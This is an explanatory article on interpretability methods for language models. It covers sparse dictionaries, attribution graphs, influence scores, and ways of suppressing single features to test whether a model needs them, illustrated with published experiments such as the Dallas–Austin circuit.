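# Testing which circuit features a language model needs: single-feature suppression and attribution weight

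## What is a circuit feature, and what does it mean for a model to need one?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. For a language model, the explanation is often a circuit, which is a set of parts and connections that together produce one behavior, such as completing a sentence with the right city. In much recent work, the parts are features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity, or sometimes a single neuron, that researchers treat as one unit of computation and can often match to a concept.

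Researchers score each feature in a circuit by estimating how much it contributed to the output. They can also suppress the feature and run the model again to see whether the answer changes. The score and the suppression test measure different things, so suppressing a high-scoring feature may leave the answer unchanged, and suppressing a low-scoring one may change it.

### From tokens to features

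A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. For a given text, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, processes text through a stack of layers. Each token position has a long list of numbers, called its residual stream, that passes through the whole stack. Each layer takes in this list, computes something from it and adds the result back, so a late layer works on the sum of the input and everything the earlier layers have added. A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the end of a sentence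 can bring in information from the word "Dallas" a few tokens earlier. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works within one position and passes the list through a set of neurons, simple units that each produce a single number, called the neuron's activation.

Most neurons in a language model respond to a mixture of unrelated things, which makes them poor units of explanation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives the usual suspected cause, called superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Each concept then corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern across neurons, rather than to a single neuron.

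To recover such directions, researchers train a second, auxiliary network called a sparse dictionary. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, the description of an open-source library for finding circuits, write it in two steps:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h̃′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the list of activations at one place in the model, and z is the list of feature activations, which are never negative and nearly all zero. The second line rebuilds a target h′ from the few active features. Training adjusts the dictionary's W and b terms to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping few features active. Because z is much longer than h, often 32 times or more, different concepts can have separate entries.

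The two main kinds of dictionary are sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input activations, so its features describe what is present at one place in the model. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features stand in for the MLP's computation. This makes circuits easier to trace, because tracing credit from an early feature to a late one requires getting through the MLPs in between, and transcoder features offer a simple route across them. In a cross-layer transcoder, the variant that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers.

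Neither kind of dictionary reproduces the model exactly. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of a small 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, and the result predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, in a set that excluded the easiest tokens. To study a single prompt, they add error terms, which make the outputs match but have no interpretation.

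### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known example comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion to *Circuit Tracing*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model assigned 98% probability to "Austin". They wanted to know whether it had reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or had memorized a similar sentence.

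The researchers built an attribution graph for the prompt, whose nodes are the active features and whose edges show how much each feature contributes to the next and to the output. Many of these features have related meanings, so the researchers sorted them by hand into groups. The "Texas" group holds features related to Texas but not specific to Dallas or Austin. The "say Austin" group holds features that push the output toward the token "Austin". One of these activates on landmarks in central Texas, but it belongs in this group because it promotes that token.

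The graph contains two main routes that meet near the output. In one, the "Dallas" features, with some help from features for the word "state", activate the "Texas" features. In the other, the "capital" features activate "say a capital", a group of features that promotes the names of capitals in general. "Texas" and "say a capital" then jointly raise the logit of "Austin", partly directly and partly through "say Austin". An edge also runs directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin", bypassing "Texas".

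All this describes the dictionary's version of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues went back to Claude itself. They suppressed five of the groups in turn, setting each group's features to −2 times their original activation, and recorded the new output:

| Group suppressed | Most likely completion | Probability of "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Austin | 98% |
| State | Austin | 91% |
| Texas | No completion above 11% | 6% |
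| Say a capital | Texas (76%) | 1% |
| Capital | Texas (66%) | 2% or less |
| Dallas | Albany (34%), Sacramento (33%) | 3% or less |

Most of the wrong answers are what one would expect from the graph. Without the "Dallas" features, the model still produces a state capital, but for the wrong state, and without "say a capital" it produces the state's name. The "state" group is also in the graph, but the model performs almost as well without it.

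The "Texas" result is less clear. The probability spread over words such as "located" and "not" instead of moving to another state's capital, as one might expect. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, reports a clearer result from the same kind of test on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. Suppressing the Texas step gave Albany, and suppressing the capital step gave "Texas". Lin calls this strong evidence for the two-step account, but not proof.

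In this example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed whole groups of features, so their results don't show which individual feature, if any, the model needed. They also picked the prompt because the method worked on it, and they estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Suppression tests whether a feature is necessary by removing it and checking whether the answer disappears. The reverse experiment tests whether the feature is sufficient by supplying it where it was missing and checking whether the answer appears. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post on how to choose between rival circuits, describes both tests using two runs of a model, a clean run that shows the behavior and a corrupted run that does not. A component is necessary if moving its activations from the corrupted run into the clean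 one disrupts the behavior, and sufficient if moving them from the clean run into the corrupted one restores it.

Two imaginary models, each with features A and B, show that neither property implies the other:

- The first answers "Austin" only when A and B are both active: each feature is necessary, and neither is sufficient.
- The second answers "Austin" when at least one of them is active: each feature is sufficient, and with both active neither is necessary.

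The Dallas circuit partly resembles both models. The "Texas" and "capital" features behave much like those of the first model, because removing either group removes the answer. The shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" resembles the second model in providing a parallel route to the same output, but it was evidently too weak to produce the answer without the "Texas" features.

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the state features are sufficient to determine which capital the model names. They ran a matching prompt about Oakland, found the features that stood for California, and activated these in the Dallas prompt while suppressing "Texas". Claude then answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability. Features for Georgia, from a prompt about Savannah, gave "Atlanta" at 78%. Hanna and colleagues repeated the California swap in Gemma-2 2B, a much smaller open model, and "Sacramento" again became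 the most likely completion. So the state features are sufficient to determine which capital the model names, provided that the rest of the circuit is promoting a capital as the answer. They aren't sufficient on their own, since the model answered "Texas" when "capital" was suppressed and "Texas" was left alone.

More than one component may pass both tests. In the toy network of *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, several candidate circuits got perfect scores for necessity and sufficiency. Two further tests on everything outside the circuit distinguished them.

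### Margin, flip and necessity count

Testing whether "the answer goes" requires a numerical measure. A common choice is the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a specified rival. When the margin is positive, the model ranks the correct answer above that rival. An intervention flips the answer if it pushes the margin below zero, reversing that ranking. A feature is necessary, in the strict sense, if suppressing it alone flips the answer.

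The Gemma experiment gives a worked case. Before the swap, "Austin" had a probability of 0.441 and "Sacramento" was not among the five most likely tokens, the last of which stood at 0.036. The margin of "Austin" over "Sacramento" was therefore at least ln(0.441/0.036), or about 2.5. Afterwards "Austin" stood at 0.087 and "Sacramento" at 0.303, which makes the margin ln(0.087/0.303), about −1.25. The answer flipped. (This took a combined intervention, with the Texas features at −4 times their activation and the California features at 10 times theirs, so it doesn't establish that either set was necessary.)

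Whether a suppression counts as a flip depends on which rival completion the answer is compared with. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "Texas" in Claude, the probability of "Austin" fell to 6% and that of "located" reached 8%, which is a flip if "located" is the rival. If the rival is "Sacramento", which was not among the six most likely completions, the margin stayed positive and the same suppression counts as no flip, even though "Austin" was no longer the most likely completion.

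A claim of necessity is thus incomplete without a measure of success, and published measures differ a good deal. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of how models match verbs to their subjects, counts a component as necessary if replacing its activation with an average reduces the model's preference for the right verb form to near zero, the point beyond which the model would prefer the wrong form. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses a weaker criterion. It sets features that respond to one particular token to zero and tests whether that token's logit drops significantly compared with zeroing randomly chosen features of similar activation. The drop appeared in all eight combinations of model and dictionary, but a token's logit can drop significantly while the token remains in first place.

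*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) shows that two measures of a feature's importance can disagree. The small model GPT-2 had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. Some features respond to one particular name as the right answer. Removing one of them cut the right answer's margin by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts where its name was the answer. Removing fifteen together still left the model correct on 98% of prompts. The features affect the margin, but the model doesn't need them to answer correctly, and the paper calls them "contributory rather than necessary".

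In the same experiment, removing a name's feature had essentially no effect on sentences with a different answer, which shows that the effect depends on the prompt. Where researchers intervene in the text can matter as much. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Claude completes a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and features for that word are already active at the line break before the last line begins. Suppressing them there cut the probability of "rabbit" from 81% to 2%. Attempts to steer the rhyme toward another word had an effect only at the line break.

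The result of a test also depends on the strength of the intervention. To make Claude give a synonym in place of an antonym, the same researchers had to inject the synonym features at about four times their natural activation. A feature that seems insufficient at one strength may therefore be sufficient at a higher one, and suppressing a feature to zero may leave the answer unchanged when suppressing it to −2 would change it. The kind of suppression sometimes makes little difference. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits found by one method had an average necessity score of 0.56 when activations were set to zero and 0.59 when they were replaced with averages. For circuits found by a second method, the scores were 0.11 and 0.14, so the method used to find the circuit mattered far more than the kind of suppression.

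A circuit's necessity count is the number of its features that are necessary when tested one at a time, with the prompt, intervention, strength and measure held fixed. If we treat each of the five Dallas groups as a single feature, and call a group necessary when suppressing it moves "Austin" out of first place, the count is four, with "state" the exception. Counting individual features takes far more work, because each needs its own run of the model and, as Ameisen and colleagues note, a graph often has hundreds of nodes even after pruning. The graph also gives each of those nodes a weight, computed without removing anything. These weights already rank the features, which raises the question of why researchers should also test them.

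## What does a feature's attribution weight measure?

Researchers compute attribution weights in two main ways. Some weights come from gradients and estimate a feature's whole effect on the output. Others come from an attribution graph and split that effect into steps.

### Activation times gradient

Let m be the quantity of interest, such as the logit of "Austin", and let a be a feature's activation on the prompt. Removing the feature means setting a to zero and letting everything after it respond, so the feature's true contribution is

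contribution = m(a) − m(0)

The gradient of m with respect to a, written ∂m/∂a, is the rate at which m changes when a changes by a tiny amount. If that rate stayed the same all the way down to zero, the contribution would be

contribution ≈ a × ∂m/∂a

A feature with activation 4 and gradient 0.5 gets a score of 4 × 0.5 = 2, which predicts that removing it would lower the logit by 2. This prediction is a first-order approximation because it replaces a curve with its tangent line at one point.

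The estimate takes little compute because a single backward pass, which developers also use to train networks, gives the gradient for every activation in the model. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced it as a shortcut for activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. The score is the difference between the feature's values on the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient on the prompt that receives the copy. The zero version above is the special case where the copied value is zero. GPT-2 XL, one of Nanda's examples, has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects with about as much compute as four runs.

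Nanda presents the method as a way to find candidates, which researchers should then test with real interventions. For that purpose, underrating a feature is worse than wasting a test on an overrated one, because the underrated feature may never get tested.

The backward pass adds up a feature's effects along every path to the output, so a × ∂m/∂a estimates its total effect. Scores can be added only for features in the same layer, because when an early feature works by activating a later one, both scores count the same effect on the logits.

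### Integrated gradients

A linear estimate of a feature's effect is unreliable when the effect is nonlinear. Suppose a feature adds 2 logits per unit of activation up to an activation of 1, and further activation adds nothing. At an activation of 4, the gradient is zero, so the score is also zero, but removing the feature would lower the output by 2 logits.

Integrated gradients address this by averaging the gradient at several points between the feature's present value a and its replacement value a′:

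contribution ≈ (a − a′) × average of ∂m/∂a between a′ and a

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use ten equally spaced points to find circuits of sparse-autoencoder features in a small model. In the example above, with a′ = 0, their points would be 0, 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 3.6. The gradient is 2 at the first three and 0 at the other seven, so the average is 0.6 and the score is 2.4. This score is much closer to the true value of 2, and with more points the error shrinks toward zero.

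The two values usually come from two inputs. For subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues pair "The teacher" with "The teachers" and define m as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". Each feature's score then estimates how much m would change if the feature took its value from the other sentence. When they have only one input, they set the replacement value to zero. They found the plain gradient accurate except in the earliest parts of the model, where it underestimated effects, so they switched to integrated gradients. This takes more computation, which grows with the number of points and with the model's depth.

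### The attribution graph

A gradient score gives a feature's total effect but doesn't show which other features transmitted it. Those paths are hard to trace because the MLPs between features respond nonlinearly, so the strength of a connection changes from input to input.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, get around this by replacing the MLP with a transcoder. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream when active. The contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t at the same position is

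a_s × (decoder of s · encoder of t)

The dot product in brackets measures how well the output of s matches the pattern that activates t. It is the same for every prompt, and only the activation a_s varies. Both factors matter, because a large dot product alone does not show that s affects t. Ameisen and colleagues found strong connections between features that never activated together in about 150 million tokens of text, and these connections probably play no part in what the model does.

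Features can also affect one another across positions, through attention heads. A head computes an attention pattern, which sets how much information it takes from each earlier position, and then applies a fixed linear transformation to that information. If we treat the attention pattern as constant, these effects are linear too.

To combine these pieces, Ameisen and colleagues build what they call a local replacement model for one prompt:

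1. They replace every MLP with its transcoder reconstruction.
2. They add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the MLP's true output and the reconstruction.
3. They freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run. They do the same with the normalization denominators, the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to control its scale.

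The error terms guarantee that the logits match the original model's on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther from it.

The edges of the attribution graph come from this model. The weight of the edge from s to t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

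where w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes from the decoder of s to the encoder of t, through the residual stream and attention heads but not through other features. When the target is an output token, the token's unembedding vector, the direction that raises its logit, takes the place of the encoder. An edge is thus a direct effect. Apart from constant bias terms, the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, the value that goes into its activation function. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a study of whether models prepare for words they have yet to write, stress that these values are exact rather than estimated, as long as the attention patterns and normalization denominators stay fixed.

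The error terms appear in the graph as nodes with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so credit traced back to an error node can't be traced any further. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

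### From edges to influence

An early feature may have no direct edge to the output and still matter through later features. Influence is the score that Ameisen and colleagues use to capture this. They replace each edge weight with its absolute value, then divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of edges, with a row for each target and a column for each source, then A² holds the combined strength of all two-step paths, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. Adding them all up gives

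B = A + A² + A³ + ⋯ = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A feature's influence is its entry in the output's row of B. If the graph includes several possible next tokens, the researchers average their rows, weighted by each token's probability.

In a small example graph, the output receives 3 from feature F2 and 1 from feature F3. F2 receives 2 from feature F1 and 2 from the input token, while F1 and F3 receive everything from the input token. After normalization, the edges into the output are 0.75 from F2 and 0.25 from F3, and the edges into F2 are 0.5 each. F1 reaches the output only through F2, so its influence is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

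| Node | One-step paths | Two-step paths | Three-step paths | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| F3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Input | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1 |

The three features' weights add up to 1.375 rather than 1 because the paths from F1 also count toward F2. The input has a weight of 1 because every path in this graph starts there. In a real graph, some paths start at error nodes instead, and the tokens' share is the fraction of the output that traces back to the prompt through features. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", that share was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with transcoders trained separately for each layer.

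Because influence is calculated from absolute values, a high score doesn't show that a feature supports the answer. Suppose F3 opposes the answer, so that its edge to the output is −1 instead of 1. The total input to the output falls from 4 to 2, and removing F3 would now raise the logit, but its influence is still 0.25. Absolute values also hide cancellation. If a feature raises the logit by one route and lowers it equally by another, its net effect is zero, but its influence counts both routes.

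Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero. In the example, F3's influence would then be zero, F2's would rise to 1 and F1's to 0.5. This keeps opposing features out of the ranking, but it also hides that anything was working against the answer. Their published pruning procedure uses absolute values instead.

Normalization also removes the units. An edge into the output is measured in logits, but influence is a relative share, so making every edge in the graph ten times larger would leave each influence score unchanged.

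### Pruning the graph

The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers keep only the most influential part. They rank the nodes by influence and keep just enough of the top ones to account for a chosen percentage of the total influence. Then they score each remaining edge by multiplying its normalized weight by the influence of its target, and prune the edges in the same way.

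The node threshold is usually 80%, while edge thresholds vary between 95% and 98%. Ameisen and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen keep 98% of edge influence, which is also the default in a packaged version of the library by Hanna and colleagues. Hanna and colleagues' paper on the library uses 95% in its example code. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of the circuits that models use to store and recall facts about a user, also uses 95%. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by hand, to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

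The choice greatly affects how many features a circuit has. The reported graph sizes below are for one prompt that asks for an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes.

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
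| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A necessity count depends on this threshold because researchers who work from a pruned graph test only the features left in it. In the hand-worked graph, F2 and F1 account for 1.125 of the features' total of 1.375, or about 82%. An 80% threshold applied to the features alone would therefore keep these two and drop F3, even though F3 supplies a quarter of the output's direct input.

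### What the calculation holds fixed

Within the graph, each feature's pre-activation and each output logit are linear in the activations of the earlier nodes. The attention patterns, normalization denominators and error terms are constants. An edge weight is therefore exactly how much the target's input would fall if the source's activation were set to zero while all other features and these constants stayed the same.

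A feature's attribution weight describes a different counterfactual from suppressing the feature in the real model and letting the rest of the computation respond. Real suppression changes the activations of later features, turning some off and others on. Attention patterns and normalization also change unless the researchers hold them fixed, and the transcoder's errors can change too.

Even the replacement model isn't fully linear, because each feature has its own activation function. Ameisen and colleagues use one that outputs zero below a threshold and leaves the value unchanged above it. In the small graph, F2 has a pre-activation of 4, and removing F1 lowers it to 2. If F2's threshold is below 2, its contribution to the output halves from 3 to 1.5, and the output's total input falls from 4 to 2.5. If the threshold is 3, F2 switches off and the total falls to 1. The attribution graph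 and F1's influence are the same in both cases.

Features that are inactive on the prompt don't appear in the graph, because an activation of zero gives every outgoing edge a weight of zero. Their inactivity may still help explain the model's output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress a group of "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because that group is inactive, but the graph omits the group by default.

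Mao and colleagues limit their claims to account for the frozen attention patterns. They call attention a "controlled estimand", meaning that they estimate a contribution through the MLPs with attention fixed by definition. When they report no detectable signal for a circuit, they mean none within that pathway. A feature that works mainly by directing attention can therefore be important despite having a low weight.

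### One logit or a margin

The weight also depends on which output researchers choose to explain. By default, Hanna and colleagues' library traces credit from the most likely next tokens, taking enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens. Hanna and Ameisen explain that each token's logit is measured relative to the average over the whole vocabulary. This makes sense because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Users can also trace credit from the difference between two logits (the margin).

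Because the direct effects are linear, a feature's attribution to the margin is its attribution to the correct answer's logit minus its attribution to the rival's. Two features can therefore rank one way for the correct answer's logit and the other way for the margin. Suppose that on the Dallas prompt a "say a capital" feature adds 2.0 to the logit of "Austin" and 1.8 to that of "Sacramento", while a "Texas" feature adds 1.0 to "Austin" and subtracts 0.5 from "Sacramento". For the logit of "Austin", "say a capital" has twice the weight of "Texas", but for the margin its weight is 0.2 and that of "Texas" is 1.5. A feature's weight for the margin also depends on the choice of rival. If the rival is the word "Texas", to which a "say a capital" feature presumably adds little, nearly all of the feature's 2.0 counts toward the margin. This fits the suppression result for Claude, which answered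 "Texas" when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "say a capital".

Hanna and Ameisen ran into the same issue when studying how models choose between "a" and "an" before a noun such as "accountant". Features for the upcoming noun accounted for only a modest share of the total influence. They think this is because much of the influence runs through features that detect the need for an article and promote both articles without helping to choose between them. Nanda recommends using the logit difference between two answers because anything that favors both equally cancels out.

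Part of a margin can also come from something other than the features on the prompt. In Nanda's example, GPT-2 chooses between "John" and "Mary", and a fixed bias favors "John" by about 1 logit, compared with a total difference of about 3. Nanda removes the bias by averaging over pairs of prompts in which the names swap roles.

A feature's attribution to the margin can be used to predict whether the model needs that feature to give its answer. If the margin is M and the feature's total signed attribution to it is c, setting the feature to zero should leave a margin of M − c, so the answer should flip if c is greater than M. Setting the feature to −2 times its activation, as in the Dallas experiment, removes three times as much, so the answer should flip if c is greater than M/3. With a margin of 2.5, c would have to be more than 2.5 for zeroing to flip the answer, and more than about 0.83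 for the −2 setting to flip it. Influence can't be used to make this prediction because it has no sign and no unit comparable to the margin's.

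## How is a single feature suppressed, and how much depends on the method?

Researchers can check such a prediction only by changing the feature's activation in the real model. The test has four steps:

1. Choose the feature, the token position and the layers at which to intervene.
2. Choose a new activation for the feature.
3. Run the model on the prompt with the new activation in place.
4. Read the margin and compare it with the margin of an unmodified run.

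A feature with activation a and decoder vector d contributes a × d to the residual stream. To give it a new activation a′, researchers add the difference:

h̃ = h + (a′ − a) × d

where h is the residual stream before the change and h̃ is the residual stream after it. If a′ is zero, this becomes h̃ = h − a × d. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a study of whether the information that researchers can read out of a model also drives its behavior, uses this formula with one such term for each feature in a set. The subtraction leaves everything else at that layer unchanged, including whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. If the feature is a single neuron, researchers simply overwrite its activation.

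In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) expresses the drop in margin as a percentage of the original margin. A fall from 4 to 3 is a 25% drop, and the answer flips when the drop exceeds 100%.

### What replaces the original activation

Most of the disagreement between methods comes from step 2. The common choices test different things:

| Method | New activation | What the test shows |
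|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Whether the answer depends on the feature being active |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a set of reference prompts | Whether the answer depends on how this prompt's activation differs from the average |
| Resampling | Its activation on another prompt, often a random one | Whether the answer depends on the activation fitting this prompt |
| Patching from a chosen prompt | Its activation on a prompt that differs in a known way | Whether the feature carries that difference |
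| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage over a set of prompts | How well the model can do without information from the feature |
| Negative multiple | For example, −2 times its activation | Whether pushing against the feature's direction changes the answer |

With mean ablation, resampling and patching, the result also depends on which other prompts the researchers use. A "Texas" feature is active on the Dallas prompt but presumably not on the matching prompt about Oakland, while a "say a capital" feature is probably about equally active on both. Copying activations from the Oakland prompt would therefore remove "Texas" but leave "say a capital" nearly unchanged. The "say a capital" feature would then look unnecessary, even though suppressing its group made Claude give a different answer. Copying activations from a prompt about the weather would remove both features.

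Zero ablation needs no other prompts, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that zero is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a model component. Zero is less arbitrary for features in a sparse dictionary, because most of them are inactive on most prompts, whereas a neuron's normal activation can be far from zero.

### A neuron group that mattered only at zero

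Yavuz found neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, for which zeroing and resampling gave opposite results. The task was ten questions about capitals, each with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". The rival answer in the margin was the other letter. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons from two layers: the six whose removal had the largest measured effect, and the next six according to a gradient estimate.

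Zeroing all 12 selected neurons at the last token of the prompt lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had no measurable effect. The selected neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their joint effect. Results were similar on reworded questions, and zeroing the group lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons looked important to how the model answers questions about capitals.

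Yavuz then gave the same neurons the activations they had on other capital questions, and the margin changed by about 1% at most. It made little difference whether the other question had the same correct letter. Replacing the activations with their average over other questions also had almost no effect.

This happens because these activations hardly vary from one question to another. Their median size was 2.53, while their median deviation from the average over the other questions was 0.12. Zeroing changes a typical neuron's activation by about 2.5, and replacing it with its value from another question changes it by roughly a twentieth as much. If the effect on the margin is proportional to the change, resampling should reduce the margin by only a little over 1%, and by less if some of the changes cancel out.

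Both results are correct. The model's preference for the right answer depends partly on a signal from these neurons, but the signal is nearly the same whichever capital is correct, so it can't be what makes the model choose Paris over Stockholm. It might reflect something all the questions share, such as their format, though Yavuz didn't establish what it represents.

None of the 12 neurons was strictly necessary, even under zero ablation. In a pilot run, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the group, and none lowered the margin by half or more.

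Yavuz describes the study's results as pilot-scale estimates. This part covers one model, 20 questions, two layers and one random control group per question. The pattern also did not recur in Yavuz's second study, on two-step questions, where activations from other questions did about as much damage as zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also found that zero and mean ablation gave whole circuits similar necessity scores. Researchers can't know in advance whether the methods will agree for a particular feature, so they need to run more than one.

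### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can harm the model's predictions. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers would have used. Spoofing adds false information, so later layers may treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion shows how much the model relied on the information in the original activation.

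Optimal ablation is meant to measure the effect of deletion with as little spoofing as possible. It replaces the activation with a constant a*, chosen to minimize the average loss over a set of prompts for the task. The loss measures how far the modified model's predictions are from the original model's. Because every prompt gets the same constant, a* can't carry information about any one of them.

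Zero and mean ablation also use constants, so neither can do less damage than a* on the same prompts. Resampling can't either, because its expected loss is an average over many possible constants, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using sentences that the model has to complete with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. The optimal constant contains no more information about the prompt than the other replacements do, so they attribute the excess damage to spoofing. By this reasoning, almost nine-tenths of the damage measured when zeroing the median component came from the zero itself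 rather than from the lost information.

Importance scores from optimal ablation also agreed best with those from patching from a matched sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation. Replacing Yavuz's neurons with their average from other questions left the margin almost unchanged, so they would presumably score as unimportant under optimal ablation too.

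The method is harder to apply to a single prompt, because the least damaging constant is then the feature's own activation, which changes nothing. Researchers could choose the constant on a larger set and then check for a flip on one prompt, but the result would depend on which set they used. The percentages also come from whole attention heads and MLPs, and may be quite different for dictionary features, for which zero is often a normal value.

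### Pushing a feature below zero

Ameisen and colleagues report that zeroing features often didn't change the model's predictions meaningfully, so they often had to use negative multiples of the original activation. They describe their choice of multiples as somewhat ad hoc. They suspect that stronger interventions are necessary because their experiments capture each mechanism incompletely. They also found that many features in a graph can have similar roles, so each one contributes only partially.

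Setting a feature's activation to a negative multiple of its original value removes the feature's contribution and also pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction. For example, changing the activation from a to −2a changes the residual stream by −3a × d, where d is the feature's decoder direction. Of that change, −a × d removes the contribution and −2a × d is the push in the opposite direction. The dictionary never produces such a state by itself, because its activations are never negative.

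As the earlier calculation with a margin of 2.5 implies, a feature can flip the answer at −2 even though the model still answers correctly without it. A flip at −2 therefore shows that the feature's direction can affect the answer, but not that the model needs the feature.

The opposite direction can also have its own meaning. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) audited sparse autoencoders trained on a toy model that had to fit 32 known features into 8 dimensions. The toy model represented some pairs of features as opposite directions, and the autoencoder gave each pair a single dictionary entry. The entry was active for one feature in the pair, and forcing it below zero produced the other. In one case, this raised the second feature's output 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average.

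If a language model stores concepts in the same way, pushing one concept's feature below zero could insert another concept. That would be spoofing in Li and Janson's sense, and the model's answer might change because of the added concept rather than the missing one.

Published multiples aren't always comparable. In the Dallas experiment, −2 meant that the researchers set each activation to −2 times its original value. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, also use a factor of −2, but describe adding the scaled vectors to the residual stream. Adding −2a × d to a feature's original a × d would leave −a × d, the same as setting the activation to −1 times its original value.

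### Features that write to many layers

A cross-layer feature contributes to the MLP outputs of several layers, so researchers have to decide which contributions to change. Ameisen and colleagues avoid the simplest method, subtracting the feature's contribution at every layer while the model runs, because it can count the same effect twice.

Suppose a feature contributes to the MLP outputs of layers 2 and 3, and the real MLP in layer 3 produces the feature's contribution there in response to the output of layer 2. Removing the contribution at layer 2 then also reduces the output of layer 3. Subtracting the contribution at layer 3 as well removes it a second time. This error can become large over many layers.

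Their alternative, constrained patching, confines the intervention to a range of layers:

1. The researchers choose a range, such as layers 1 to 5.
2. They take the MLP outputs from the unmodified run and change the feature's contribution to each output in the range.
3. They hold the outputs in the range at these new values, so the MLPs there can't respond to one another's changes.
4. They let the MLPs after the range respond normally, with attention patterns fixed at their original values.

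The choice of last layer involves a trade-off. If the range ends early, the feature's contributions to later layers remain, but if it ends late, it may include the features that would have passed the effect on to the output, which can then no longer respond. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Analytics" promote this answer mostly through other features in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing an "Analytics" feature to level off before layer 13 and to shrink as the range extended further.

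The range used for each group of features in this example was the one that suppressed the logit most. This is a reasonable way to look for an effect, but it favors large results. A random control would need the same search to give a fair comparison.

When attention is frozen, the test misses any effect a feature has by changing attention, as the attribution graph does. Freezing also makes the direct effect of one feature on another nearly certain to match the graph, as Ameisen and colleagues note, so the informative check is whether the effect continues to later features and the output. Birardi and Paulo avoid this problem by leaving attention free, but they add the scaled vectors at the downstream layers, so their interventions may count some effects twice.

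### When random features also remove the answer

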